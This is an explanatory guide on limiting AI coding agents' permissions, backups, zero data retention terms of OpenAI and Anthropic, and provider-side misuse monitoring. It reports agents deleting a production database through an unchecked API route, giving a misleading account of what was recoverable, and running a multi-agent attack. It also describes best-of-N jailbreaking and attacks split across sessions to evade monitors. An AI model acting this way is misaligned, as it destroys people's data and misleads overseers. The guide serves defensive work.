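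Most development needs no production data. *Synthetic data*, invented records in the right format, is enough to test an ordinary refund. Some bugs appear only with an odd sequence of real events, such as a partial refund followed by a disputed charge. For these, the company can supply *masked data*, which are real records with the identifying fields replaced. The masking job should give each shopper one false name and use it in every record, so that related records still match. It should run before the data reaches any system the agent can use. Masked records still need protection, because someone who has a shopper's receipt could match its exact amount and time to a record and learn what else the shopper bought.

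When the agent needs current data, it can query a *read-only replica*, a copy that is updated from the live database but that the agent can't change. Anthropic says a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can write to production. This is true of damage to the data, because a replica protects integrity (the records stay correct), but it doesn't protect confidentiality. An agent with unrestricted access to the replica could read all two million of the company's shopper records, and every query result would enter the transcript and go to the model provider. The theft from Claude Cowork also didn't require changing any of the victim's files.

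The replica should therefore give the refund agent only a restricted view, such as one shop's refunds without names, and limit the number of rows per query. The replica can't serve as a backup, because if someone deletes a table from the live database, the replica normally deletes its copy within seconds.

### Approving one exact action

Once the code is fixed, the company may still have to retry 312 failed refunds in production. A shell or a general database login would let the agent do that and almost anything else. A safer option is to give the agent a narrow `retry_refund` function, which could accept a refund's reference number, confirm that the original payment failed and refuse amounts above a set limit.

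Railway offers agents a fixed set of tools through its MCP server, which lets the company decide in advance which mistakes are possible. Abdelwahab claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that goes too far, because an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project.

A *dry run* calculates what an operation would do without carrying it out. Here it would produce a list of 312 refunds worth $18,720, which a person could compare with the shop's complaint. Railway's dashboard similarly collects proposed changes and displays them before they take effect. This didn't help PocketOS, because the agent sent its request to an older programming interface that skipped this step, so a check needs to cover every route to the operation it protects.

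The approval should cover only what the person saw. After the dry run, the company's approval service could store a record like this:

```json
{
  "operation": "retry_refund",
  "environment": "production",
  "refund_list_sha256": "9f2c...",
  "count": 312,
  "total_usd": 18720,
  "requested_by": "refund-agent for dev-17",
  "approved_by": "payments-lead",
  "expires": "2026-10-07T15:30:00Z",
  "uses": 1
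}
```

The third field is a *hash*, a fingerprint calculated from the full list of refunds and amounts. The refund service recalculates it before paying. If the agent has added a refund or changed an amount, the hashes differ and the service refuses the request. The record also expires and works only once, so the agent can't use it for a second batch.

Santos-Grueiro's PORTICO system withdraws permissions the agent no longer needs. Santos-Grueiro notes that a system handling several requests at once must check the permission again immediately before the action. Otherwise, cancelling a permission won't stop an action the system has already allowed. The refund service has a similar problem, since an employee may retry one of the 312 refunds by hand after the dry run. The service should check each refund's status immediately before paying it.

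These protections work only if the agent has no other way to act. If it also has the database password, it can change the refund records without approval. The company should reserve this kind of approval for a few serious actions, because people readily approve routine prompts.

### Backups the agent cannot delete

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS's backups were on the same volume as its live data, so one request deleted both, and that the company had to start rebuilding records by hand. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway, which keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, has since recovered all the data. By both accounts, PocketOS could not restore its database without Railway's help.

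Railway (2026) announced on May 1 that deletions through its API would become permanent only after 48 hours, as deletions in its dashboard already did. Customers can undo a mistaken deletion if they notice it in that time. But if an agent deletes a little-used database on a Friday evening, the 48 hours end on Sunday evening, before the office reopens. The delay also doesn't protect records that an agent overwrites with wrong values.

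The payments company therefore needs backups in another cloud account, with credentials that the agent, its broker and the developers do not have. Many storage services can also lock a file so that not even an administrator can delete it before a set date.

The company's promise to delete shops' data within 30 days limits how long this lock can last. If the live system deletes a record on day 20, the previous night's backup still contains it and must be deleted by day 30, so the lock can last no more than about ten days. A longer lock would force the company to delete live records sooner or change its promise.

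Teams should also practise restoring the database before an emergency. According to Replit's documentation, its ordinary rollback feature doesn't restore the production database, which needs a separate procedure. Teams also shouldn't rely on the agent's account of what is recoverable, as SaaStr's experience showed.

### One change from issue to release

Suppose a shop reports that its refunds fail, and a support employee opens an issue. Some of the text comes from outside the company, so the issue doesn't start the agent automatically. A developer reads it and starts the session. The permissions are then divided as follows.

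| Step | Who acts | Permission used | What the agent cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the task | Requesting developer | Start an agent session on one repository | Start work from an outsider's message |
| Find the cause | Agent | Read one repository and, through the broker, one shop's refund errors | Log in to production |
| Propose a fix | Agent | Push to one branch and open a pull request | Change the main branch |
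| Test it | Build system | Run the branch without secrets | Obtain a credential through its tests |
| Review and merge | Second developer, plus the workflow owner if build files changed | Approve and merge | Approve or merge its own work |
| Build the release | Release job, started by a release engineer | Use a temporary publishing identity | Start the job or alter its cache |
| Deploy | Release engineer | Approve one package, identified by its hash | Deploy, or substitute another package |
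| Retry failed refunds | Payments lead approves; refund service pays | Run `retry_refund` once on the approved list | Add refunds or change amounts |
| Restore data, if needed | Database administrator | Read the backup account | Reach or delete the backups |

The second developer may also be the release engineer, since a company with 40 developers can't assign a different person to every row. But the requesting developer should not be able to review, merge and deploy the change alone.

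If an outage happens at three in the morning, only one engineer may be awake, leaving nobody to give the second approval. The company can give that engineer an emergency login that skips the second approval, alerts a manager when it is used and expires after an hour. A colleague should review all the engineer's changes the next day. An agent should never have access to the emergency login, even if it is helping the engineer diagnose the outage.

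## What a zero data retention agreement covers when agents use tools

Every model call in the bug fix sends the shopper's name to the model provider, and the payments company relies on its ZDR agreement to ensure that no copy stays there. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the agreement applies to data at rest, meaning data in lasting storage. The agreement works well for a plain question and answer, but an agent may also upload files, run code on the provider's servers and send data to other companies, and much of that falls outside the agreement.

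### Training and retention are separate promises

A provider that promises not to train on data can still store every prompt, because that promise limits only how the provider uses the data. Limiting how long the data exists takes a separate promise not to retain it.

OpenAI has not trained its models on API data since March 1, 2023, unless the customer opts in. By default, it keeps logs that may contain prompts and responses for up to 30 days. Anthropic doesn't train on commercial customers' prompts unless they agree, and according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*, it deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days.

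On consumer accounts, the training setting also changes the retention period. Anthropic's *Data usage*, as it stood in June 2026, lists a period of five years for Free, Pro and Max users who allow training and 30 days for those who don't. A developer who turns training off on a personal account therefore still has data retained for 30 days.

The standard 30-day retention period is too long for the payments company. If a shop's record arrives on day 0 and a developer pastes it into a prompt on day 5, the provider may keep it until day 35, five days past the company's deadline. A stored copy can also leak in a break-in or become subject to a court order, even if the provider has promised not to train on it.

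The company's contract should contain both promises, because a provider could in theory use a prompt for another purpose before discarding it. The company should also check for an anonymization clause. Where a contract permits it, Anthropic may anonymize an organization's data for research or statistics and keep the result longer.

### What the provider may still store

OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs can hold prompts, responses and metadata derived from them, such as a classifier's verdict. Approved customers can choose between two controls. Modified Abuse Monitoring excludes customer content from these logs but does not affect application state. Zero data retention (ZDR) excludes the same content and also turns off stored responses on OpenAI's two main endpoints, the API addresses used to call its models.

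Without ZDR, the Responses API stores each response for at least 30 days by default. A company with only Modified Abuse Monitoring could therefore have none of its prompts in OpenAI's abuse logs but still have whole conversations stored in application state.

OpenAI and Anthropic both treat temporary prompt caches as compatible with ZDR. *Prompt caching* lets the provider avoid processing the same opening text again, which saves a lot of computation in an agent loop because every call repeats the earlier messages. The cache holds numbers that the model calculated from the text. OpenAI may keep them, encrypted, for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model. Anthropic holds them in memory for the cache's set lifetime and then deletes them.

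Anthropic also caches the *schema* a customer supplies to fix the format of the model's answers. It keeps the schema for up to 24 hours after its last use. Anthropic tells healthcare customers not to put patient information in a schema, and the payments company should keep shoppers' details out of schemas too.

Even under ZDR, providers may keep some content they consider harmful. Anthropic may keep a session's inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag the session. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, according to its help page on ZDR agreements. OpenAI scans image and file inputs for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected images for human review. Anthropic may also keep data where the law requires it, and both providers can require retention for particular models.

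When a classifier flags a model call, the retained data can include more than the message that triggered it. If the 25th call in the bug fix is flagged, its input is the whole message list, including the log lines from the first prompt. Anthropic could then keep the shopper's name for two years. The payments company can't rule this out, so it should either replace names with placeholders before log lines enter a prompt or add an exception to its promise to the shops.

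### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

Neither company dates its main retention page. The table gives the terms as of autumn 2026, after OpenAI's video service shut down on September 24. It covers customers with ZDR when no exception for flagged content applies.

| Feature | OpenAI API | Anthropic API |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model call | Covered; response storage forced off | Covered |
| Hosted code execution | Container keeps files until it expires or someone deletes it | Not covered; container data kept up to 30 days |
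| Uploaded files | Not covered; kept until deleted or until a set expiry | Not covered; kept until deleted or until a set expiry |
| Batches (jobs that run later) | Not covered; kept until deleted | Not covered; kept 29 days |
| Managed agents | Not covered; kept until deleted | Not covered; transcripts kept until deleted |
| Memory between calls | Stored conversations not covered; kept until deleted | Memory tool covered, because the customer stores the data |
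| Web tools | Outside services apply their own terms | Search and fetch covered, except with dynamic filtering; websites may keep request data |
| MCP servers called by the provider | Server's owner sets the period | Not covered; standard retention, plus the owner's own terms |
| Prompt caching | Allowed; up to 24 hours | Allowed; held in memory for the cache's lifetime |

Most of these differences depend on whose computer runs the tool. Anthropic's bash, text editor and memory tools run in the customer's environment, and their results reach Anthropic only in the next ordinary model call, which ZDR covers. With a hosted container, the provider must store the container's files between calls.

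By the same principle, ZDR coverage for MCP depends on which machine contacts the MCP server. When Claude Code on a laptop contacts the server directly, the reply enters the next model call like any other tool result, and ZDR covers Anthropic's copy. When a program uses Anthropic's MCP connector, Anthropic's servers contact the MCP server, and ZDR doesn't cover the data. In both cases, the MCP server's owner receives the request and may keep it.

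An auditor should record how long a feature retains data as well as whether ZDR covers it, because an ineligible feature can delete data sooner than an eligible one. Anthropic classes its message threads as ineligible, although it keeps them encrypted in memory and deletes them within an hour of their last use. OpenAI's cache can last up to 24 hours on an endpoint that qualifies for ZDR. OpenAI's Responses API also has a background mode that writes a response to disk for roughly ten minutes so the customer's program can collect it.

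Data kept "until deleted" can remain for weeks after the customer deletes it. OpenAI removes objects from its older Assistants API 30 days after the customer deletes them, and Anthropic can take up to 30 days to clear deleted chats from its back-end systems. If the payments company deleted a shop's data from either service on day 10, a copy could remain until day 40.

### When a ZDR customer uses a feature that stores data

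If a company has a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement with OpenAI and its program sets `store` to true on a Responses API call, OpenAI treats the value as false. But if the program uploads a company log to the files endpoint, OpenAI may store the log until somebody deletes it, even though ZDR is on.

Anthropic's API lets customers with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement use features that aren't eligible for ZDR. Anthropic describes this as "a choice to step outside your ZDR arrangement" for the data those features handle. But a developer who has never read the agreement may make that choice, and so may the agent itself, if it writes a script that calls the API.

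When a customer with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement uses a feature the agreement doesn't cover, Anthropic's API does not block the request, although Anthropic's servers are able to. The API already blocks requests that use ineligible features for organizations that handle American health records under the privacy law HIPAA, with a few exceptions for tools that run on the customer's side. It returns an error that names the ineligible feature.

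Zero data retention (ZDR) is stricter for Claude Code under a Claude Enterprise plan. When this version of ZDR is on, Anthropic disables certain features that need to store prompts or responses. It blocks them on its servers, so a developer who tries to use one gets an error even if the feature still appears in the terminal.

The payments company can add its own block for the nightly jobs, whose traffic to Anthropic already passes through a proxy that checks the credential. The proxy could refuse requests to the paths for files, batches and managed agents. Blocking those paths won't stop hosted code execution or the MCP connector, because both use the same path as ordinary model calls. To block them, the proxy would have to read the list of tools in each request and refuse any request that includes either one, without saving the request.

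### Managed agents that run tools on the customer's servers

With a *managed agent*, the provider runs both the harness and the model. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, customers can supply their own sandbox, in which case sensitive files and data stay within the customer's perimeter while the agent loop runs on Anthropic's infrastructure.

The statement about sensitive data is true only of data that the tools don't return. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes how a program on the customer's server, called a worker, collects a task from Anthropic, runs the tool call Claude requests locally, and sends the result back to Anthropic. If the tool reads a log entry containing a shopper's name, the result includes that name. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, Anthropic keeps the session's event history, and the customer can fetch all of it.

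Although the commands run on the customer's server, Anthropic keeps the transcript until the customer deletes the session. Anthropic also stores the agent's skills and memory.

Anthropic sells another product with a confusingly similar name, *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents*, which puts the whole service on the customer's infrastructure, including the part that runs the agent. Managed agents are generally ineligible for ZDR, but Anthropic exempts this product from that rule. If a contract mentions only "self-hosted agents", a reader can't tell which product the company bought.

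OpenAI's managed agents have the same split between the sandbox and the session. *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced their public beta on September 10. The service keeps session state so that an agent can continue its work later. OpenAI says the service doesn't support ZDR, even with a self-hosted sandbox.

The payments company could still use a managed agent for work without customer data, or delete each session as soon as it has exported the records it needs. Deleting sessions would depend on the company's own deletion job running every time. The nightly package update is simpler to keep within ZDR if the company runs the harness in its own virtual machine, as planned, and makes only ordinary model calls.

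### Where requests leave the agreement

ZDR applies to an organization's account. If a developer uses a personal login or another organization's API key, the session isn't covered, even if the laptop, repository and command are the same. Anthropic enables ZDR separately for each organization, including new ones that a customer creates under an existing account.

Anthropic also has two agreements. One covers the API and Claude Code when it uses the company's API key. The other covers Claude Code when developers sign in through Claude Enterprise. If the payments company's developers use Enterprise logins and its nightly jobs use an API key, it needs both.

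Neither agreement covers everything Anthropic sells to businesses. ZDR doesn't cover a failed prompt that a developer pastes into the playground on Anthropic's Console, or the refund files when an employee opens them in Claude Cowork. Anthropic's Compliance API, which lets administrators review their organization's activity, can supply transcripts of Cowork and Claude Code sessions on users' machines. Anthropic stores these transcripts for six years unless the organization has set a fixed period of its own. The API doesn't capture local sessions under ZDR.

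Claude Code's `/feedback` command sends Anthropic the conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. The developer can also include the same project's other sessions from the past seven days, so a report about a display fault on Friday could include Monday's refund session. Setting `DISABLE_FEEDBACK_COMMAND` to `1` turns the command off. Claude Code also sometimes asks users to share a transcript after they rate a session, but it doesn't ask users in organizations with ZDR.

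ZDR also doesn't bind outside recipients, such as the owner of a remote MCP server or of a website that the agent visits.

Buying the model through a cloud company can change who holds the data. These are the routes to Claude that Anthropic lists:

| Route | Company that processes the data | Source of a ZDR commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Anthropic | Anthropic, on request |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic, on request |
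| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon's terms |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Anthropic, on request |
| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google's terms |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Terms for the customer's Azure subscription |

Two of these routes run through Amazon and two through Google, so knowing that a company uses Claude on AWS isn't enough to tell whose promise applies. Changing the route also doesn't redirect all of Claude Code's traffic. As of June 2026, its WebFetch tool sent the name of each website to Anthropic for a safety check by default, but not the full address or the page, whichever cloud supplied the model.

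Coding products from other companies fall under separate contracts. GitHub has its own ZDR agreement with Anthropic for generally available Claude features in Copilot, but it excludes some beta and preview features, and Anthropic may retain data from those. The payments company's agreement with Anthropic does not cover requests that GitHub sends from its own account. If developers also use Cursor or Gemini CLI, the company needs a written retention commitment from each vendor. If a vendor passes prompts to another model company, the commitment should cover that company too.

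### How to check a deployment

An auditor can't inspect the provider's disks, so the check relies on the contract, the account settings and the requests that the agents actually send. The work can follow this order:

1. List every place where an agent runs, including laptops, build servers and scheduled jobs. For each one, record the product, the login or key it uses, and the organization that owns the login.

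2. Confirm ZDR for each organization in the contract and on the provider's settings page. Then check the smaller units inside it. An OpenAI project can switch off the organization's retention controls, and an Anthropic workspace can have 30-day retention turned on so that its users can reach a model that requires it.

3. Restrict where developers can sign in. For Claude Code, the managed settings `forceLoginMethod` and `forceLoginOrgUUID` can require that claude.ai logins belong to the ZDR organization. Stray API keys need a separate search, since a session that uses another organization's key isn't covered.

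4. Compare the features in use with the provider's table. The company's own programs deserve the most attention, because Anthropic's API won't refuse an ineligible request. Useful terms to look for include `code_execution`, `mcp_servers` and the paths for files and batches.

5. List the outside recipients, such as MCP servers, websites and cloud companies. Record what each one receives and how long it keeps it. If the owner of a tool won't give a period, the agent shouldn't send it shoppers' data.

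6. Turn off feedback, then try the controls with invented data. A personal login should fail on a company laptop, and the proxy should refuse a file upload from a nightly job.

7. Save dated copies of the contract, settings and feature tables. Repeat the check when the company adopts a new model or tool, and at least every quarter, because providers can change an undated page without the customer noticing.

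A successful test in step 6 shows that the company has blocked one route, but not that Anthropic deleted an ordinary prompt. The customer has to trust Anthropic to have deleted it or confirm the deletion through any audit rights in the contract.

### Five actions by the payments company's agent

The classifications below assume that the company has both Anthropic agreements, uses a model that is eligible for ZDR and triggers no flag.

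| Action | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sends log lines and source code in a model call from a laptop | Covered | Anthropic stores neither the prompt nor the response after replying |
| Runs the tests in the laptop's sandbox and returns the output | Covered | The command runs locally, and its output enters an ordinary model call |
| Uploads a list of 312 failed refunds and totals them with hosted code execution | Excluded | Anthropic keeps the file until someone deletes it and container data for up to 30 days |
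| Updates packages through a managed agent whose tools run on the company's build server | Excluded | Anthropic keeps the session transcript until someone deletes it |
| Asks a vendor's remote MCP server about a disputed payment | Dependent on a third party | The vendor receives the query and sets its own retention period |

The company can still do both excluded tasks under ZDR. A short script in the local sandbox can total the refunds, and the company's own harness can run the package update. For the disputed payment, the agent should send the vendor a case number instead of the shopper's details. If the vendor needs those details, the payments company has to negotiate a deletion date that keeps its promise to the shops.

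## Monitoring advanced models without giving the provider the data

The payments company's ZDR agreement does not apply to every Claude model. Anthropic calls its most capable models *Covered Models* and by default keeps their prompts and outputs for at least 30 days. It adopted this rule because some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests, which a provider can't do if it stores nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI have since designed systems that compare requests without letting the provider's staff read the customer's data.

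### What one request can't show

Providers check individual requests for misuse even under zero data retention (ZDR). Each of an agent's calls repeats the session's earlier messages, so ZDR hides little within a session. It mainly keeps the provider from linking different sessions, accounts, or agents that divide up a task.

Suppose a thief steals the API key for the company's nightly jobs. He asks how to recognize an outdated web server in one session, for a script that contacts a list of addresses in another, and for help sorting the replies in a third. A security engineer might send any of these requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports a similar example from OpenAI, in which requests that look like ordinary research add up to an attempted cyberattack.

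Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation had an independent 0.5% chance of working, an attacker who sent 300 would have about a 78% chance of at least one success. A reviewer who saw only the successful prompt would not know about the other 299.

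Real attackers also spread their work across agents and sessions. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), Anthropic described an operation in September that targeted roughly 50 organizations. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The same kind of monitoring can reveal an agent that breaks into an internal database with no attacker involved.

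It is less clear how much text the provider needs to store. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research as saying that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some information over time. In his view, the companies disagree about how much raw content they need besides the signals derived from it. Anthropic already keeps classifier results under ZDR, and a run of near-misses from one key might stand out in those results. But a classifier's score covers only the behaviour it was built to detect. If investigators learn of a new attack method in the third week, they need the stored text to search the first two weeks for it.

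The case for exactly 30 days is weaker. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argues for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing why that period should be 30 days. A patient attacker could also wait more than 30 days between steps.

### From Anthropic's rule to customer-held records

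Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that by April 2, 2026, staff had completed an internal report on how different retention policies could improve the company's safeguards. The 30-day rule took effect about two months later, on June 9, with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology.

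Under this rule, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags potential harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

Many regulated customers still could not accept the arrangement. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a company adding another trusted data vendor must notify its own customers, update contracts and meet internal storage rules. Some companies must also control who sees privileged legal material or drug-safety reports.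 The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on private questions, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

On August 19, OpenAI previewed *Private Safety Processing* (PSP), which it presented as a way to keep offering ZDR on its most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* contrasted PSP with Anthropic's retention rule. Anthropic announced its own alternative, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* (EFS), on September 1 and opened a public beta on November 23. EFS still requires data from the Mythos and Fable models to be kept for 30 days, but the customer can hold it.

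Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six models: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from June, their 5.1 versions from August 31, and their 5.2 versions from November 9. Any commercial customer can use the Fable models, while Anthropic limits Mythos to approved partners. Claude Opus 5.5 is not on the list, so the payments company can still use it under ZDR.

Some customers can also use the three Fable models under ordinary ZDR for a limited time, as a bridge to EFS. This option covers only their internal business applications, and Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check the traffic. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts eligible organizations, and others can ask to be considered. Anthropic can change or withdraw the arrangement.

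### One alert under Anthropic's design

If the payments company had EFS when the thief used its stolen key, Anthropic would process each request as usual, then transfer the prompt and response to the company's Amazon or Google storage and delete the temporary copy. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's documentation, reports that the encrypted records may also include the model's reasoning. The company would control the encryption keys, access policies and audit logs.

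Automated software then reads the stored records and looks for patterns across requests. Jon Turow, who heads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models, told Bloomberg about occasional 15-minute scans. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software.

If the scan detects the thief's pattern, the software creates a *Safety Case*. According to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the case includes its status, the category of harm and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but not the prompts or responses. The company can retrieve the case from its storage or through an API and add it to its other security alerts. Anthropic also receives an alert and some monitoring metadata, but cannot open the conversations. The company's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic.

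Abdullahi reports that the team reviews the flagged transcripts, whereas Exame reports that the customer's staff cannot read the stored records directly. Both could be true if the team uses an approved tool or works from its own copies of the sessions. The payments company should find out whether its investigators can open the transcripts before it relies on EFS, because a transcript identifier alone would not help them much.

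It also needs someone to handle the cases. Suppose the developers run 100,000 agent sessions a year and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand. The team would receive 100 false cases a year, and a single real case would be 1 of 101. These rates are invented, so the company should measure its own during the beta.

An auditor needs to ask which parts of EFS a company has turned on, because in September Anthropic described customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options. Exame reports that, on Anthropic's own platform, EFS covers only calls to the Messages API in a workspace configured for it. Uploaded files, batch results and managed agent sessions are not covered, much as under ZDR.

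### OpenAI's three arrangements

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a preview of PSP, which works in a similar way. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, and the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.

OpenAI's API documentation now distinguishes three arrangements. One of them, *ZDR with Private Safety Processing*, keeps the content in storage the customer controls. The customer must set up that storage and meet further technical requirements, which OpenAI describes in a separate guide.

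*Private Retention with Private Safety Processing*, formerly called Eyes Off, stores the content in encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI excludes these logs from human review unless the law requires it. OpenAI may keep flagged requests and a sample of others, so an ordinary bug fix could end up in the logs. In August, OpenAI said the customer would control the keys for content on its servers. Its current description of Private Retention mentions encryption but not who controls the keys, and it refers customers to the technical white paper on Private Safety Processing. The payments company's contract should specify who controls the keys.

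*Safety Retention* gives OpenAI much more access. When its classifiers detect a possible violation, OpenAI may keep the content and have people read it. Retention of other content doesn't change.

| | EFS | ZDR with PSP | Private Retention with PSP | Safety Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored content | In the customer's cloud account | In storage the customer controls | On OpenAI's infrastructure | Flagged content, with OpenAI |
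| Can the provider's staff read it? | No | No | Only if the law requires it | Yes |
| What the provider's staff learn from a flag | An alert and metadata | Category and severity | Category and severity | The content itself |
| Who investigates | Customer | Customer | Customer, from its own records | OpenAI, and the customer if it wishes |

After written notice, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ordinary ZDR for a particular customer, and Private Retention or Safety Retention then applies. It limits Safety Retention to what is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its ZDR offer for advanced models is therefore conditional, as Anthropic's is, although OpenAI's default is ZDR and Anthropic's is retention. Private Retention and Safety Retention support only three of OpenAI's endpoints, fewer than ZDR does.

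Appeals are awkward under any system that keeps content from the provider. If OpenAI restricts the payments company's account because of a false alarm, the company can investigate using its own records and choose what to share. But to prove that a session was harmless, it may have to show OpenAI the data that PSP withheld. It should replace shoppers' names before sharing any data. In August, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives. A customer of either provider should get written answers on how long it has to respond to an alert and whether the provider can suspend its account in the meantime.

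### Whether customer-held storage is as private as ZDR

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes EFS as giving customers complete privacy, "the same as a zero data retention policy". This is a fair description of what Anthropic stores, provided it deletes the temporary copies, but not of the customer's position, because under ordinary zero data retention no monitoring archive exists anywhere.

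At 20,000 completions a day, the payments company's archive would hold 600,000 records at any time. These records would be as sensitive as the transcripts on the company's laptops. A thief who got into the archive and could decrypt it would have a month of the company's agent work.

The archive also breaks the company's promise to the shops. A copy made any time after a record arrives outlasts the deadline, whether it is kept in the company's own storage or under the provider's standard 30-day retention. The company could promise 60 days instead, since an agent might read a record on the last day that record is in the live system. Otherwise, the company has to keep shops' data out of the prompts.

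Customer-held storage also changes who might have to hand over data in a lawsuit. When a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs in the New York Times's copyright case, OpenAI said its ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never stored their data. A customer that holds its own archive could receive such an order directly. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* adds that neither company has addressed whether a suit against the AI provider could reach logs on a customer's servers.

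Controlling the encryption keys is useful, but it doesn't make the content unreadable to the provider's software. According to the same critique, software has to decrypt the data to scan it, wherever the data is. For example, in OpenAI's existing key management service, which is separate from PSP, the customer's key stays outside OpenAI's systems, but the customer gives OpenAI a role that can use the key to encrypt and decrypt. Customers can stop future reading by withdrawing that kind of permission, but they can't undo what the software has already read.

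### What customers still have to take on trust

At the time of the announcements, neither company had published an independent audit of its design. Anthropic had published a white paper on its June retention policy but few technical details about EFS. OpenAI's documentation now cites an OpenAI white paper on PSP. A security team can use a vendor's white paper to look for flaws in the design, but can't establish from it that the running service follows that design.

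Gogia considers this kind of monitoring entirely feasible but difficult to verify. A customer's storage logs can show that the scanning software opened a record at 02:10, but not what it did with the contents, whether the provider kept a temporary copy, or which attacks the software missed. Diario TI's *Anthropic lanza EFS* likewise argues that how well the system detects abuse and reduces false positives will need to be evaluated at a larger scale.

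Endorsements of EFS from large customers are weak evidence on these points. Anthropic consulted more than 100 of these customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important, and their involvement suggests that the storage arrangement meets real legal needs. But Help Net Security calls them a self-selected group, and their published statements are mostly about who holds the data rather than detection rates.

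*Confidential computing* could make some of the privacy claims easier to check. It runs software in a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator can't normally inspect. Through *remote attestation*, the hardware signs a statement identifying the software it is running, so the customer can check that it matches an approved version. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such methods give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone, and lists software updates, appeals and trust boundaries among the remaining challenges. Attestation identifies a program, but somebody still has to confirm that the program sends out nothing except the agreed signal, and repeat that review after each update.

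OpenAI is also running early tests of what it calls private inference, according to Metz. This would hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even while its systems process them, which PSP and EFS do not promise to do.

### Where the data sits on each cloud

A customer who buys Claude through a cloud company has to check separately where the standard 30-day copy is stored and who runs EFS. The second column gives Anthropic's account of the standard copy, and the third describes the November beta.

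| Route | Standard 30-day copy | EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform | Held by Anthropic | Available |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Held by Anthropic | Available |
| Amazon Bedrock | Stays in AWS | Available; Amazon runs the safeguards |
| Google Cloud | Stays in Google Cloud | Available; Google runs the safeguards on Google-managed deployments |
| Microsoft Foundry | Set for each Azure subscription; location not specified | Planned |

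"Stays in AWS" doesn't establish who may read the data, so the company should check Amazon's own terms and service documentation. The same applies to Google. On Foundry, Anthropic processes the data, and a customer should assume that Anthropic also holds the retained copy unless the contract specifies otherwise. A Foundry customer with ZDR has to create a separate Azure subscription to use a Covered Model.

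In September, Anthropic also named Claude Enterprise and Claude Code among the products that EFS would support, but Help Net Security's list of routes for the November beta doesn't mention Claude Enterprise. If the payments company's developers sign in through Claude Enterprise, the company should ask whether the beta covers them.

Anthropic charges nothing extra for EFS, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storage, data operations and key management. Turow expects those fees to be "immaterial". Staff time could cost the payments company more, since someone has to protect the archive and investigate the alerts.

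### The payments company's choice

The refund agent handles shoppers' data, so the simplest choice is to keep the existing ZDR agreement and use a model that is not on the Covered Models list. If that model can fix the company's bugs, the company gains little from adding an archive and a queue of alerts. ZDR's exception for flagged content still applies, so the company should keep replacing names in log lines.

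For work without customer data, the company can create a separate workspace and have an administrator turn on retention for it in the Claude Console. The nightly package update is a good fit if the repository contains no shop records, including any that somebody copied into a test file. The administrator also issues a new API key, which only the nightly jobs should hold. The company's other workspaces keep ZDR, but the new one has no ZDR even for cheaper models, because Anthropic doesn't offer it anywhere that users can reach a Covered Model.

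Developers who sign in through Claude Enterprise need to be separated differently, because their retention setting applies to the whole organization. Anthropic offers to help set up a second organization for them. The company should keep using `forceLoginOrgUUID` to tie most laptops to the ZDR organization, so that a developer can't work on a refund bug in the second one.

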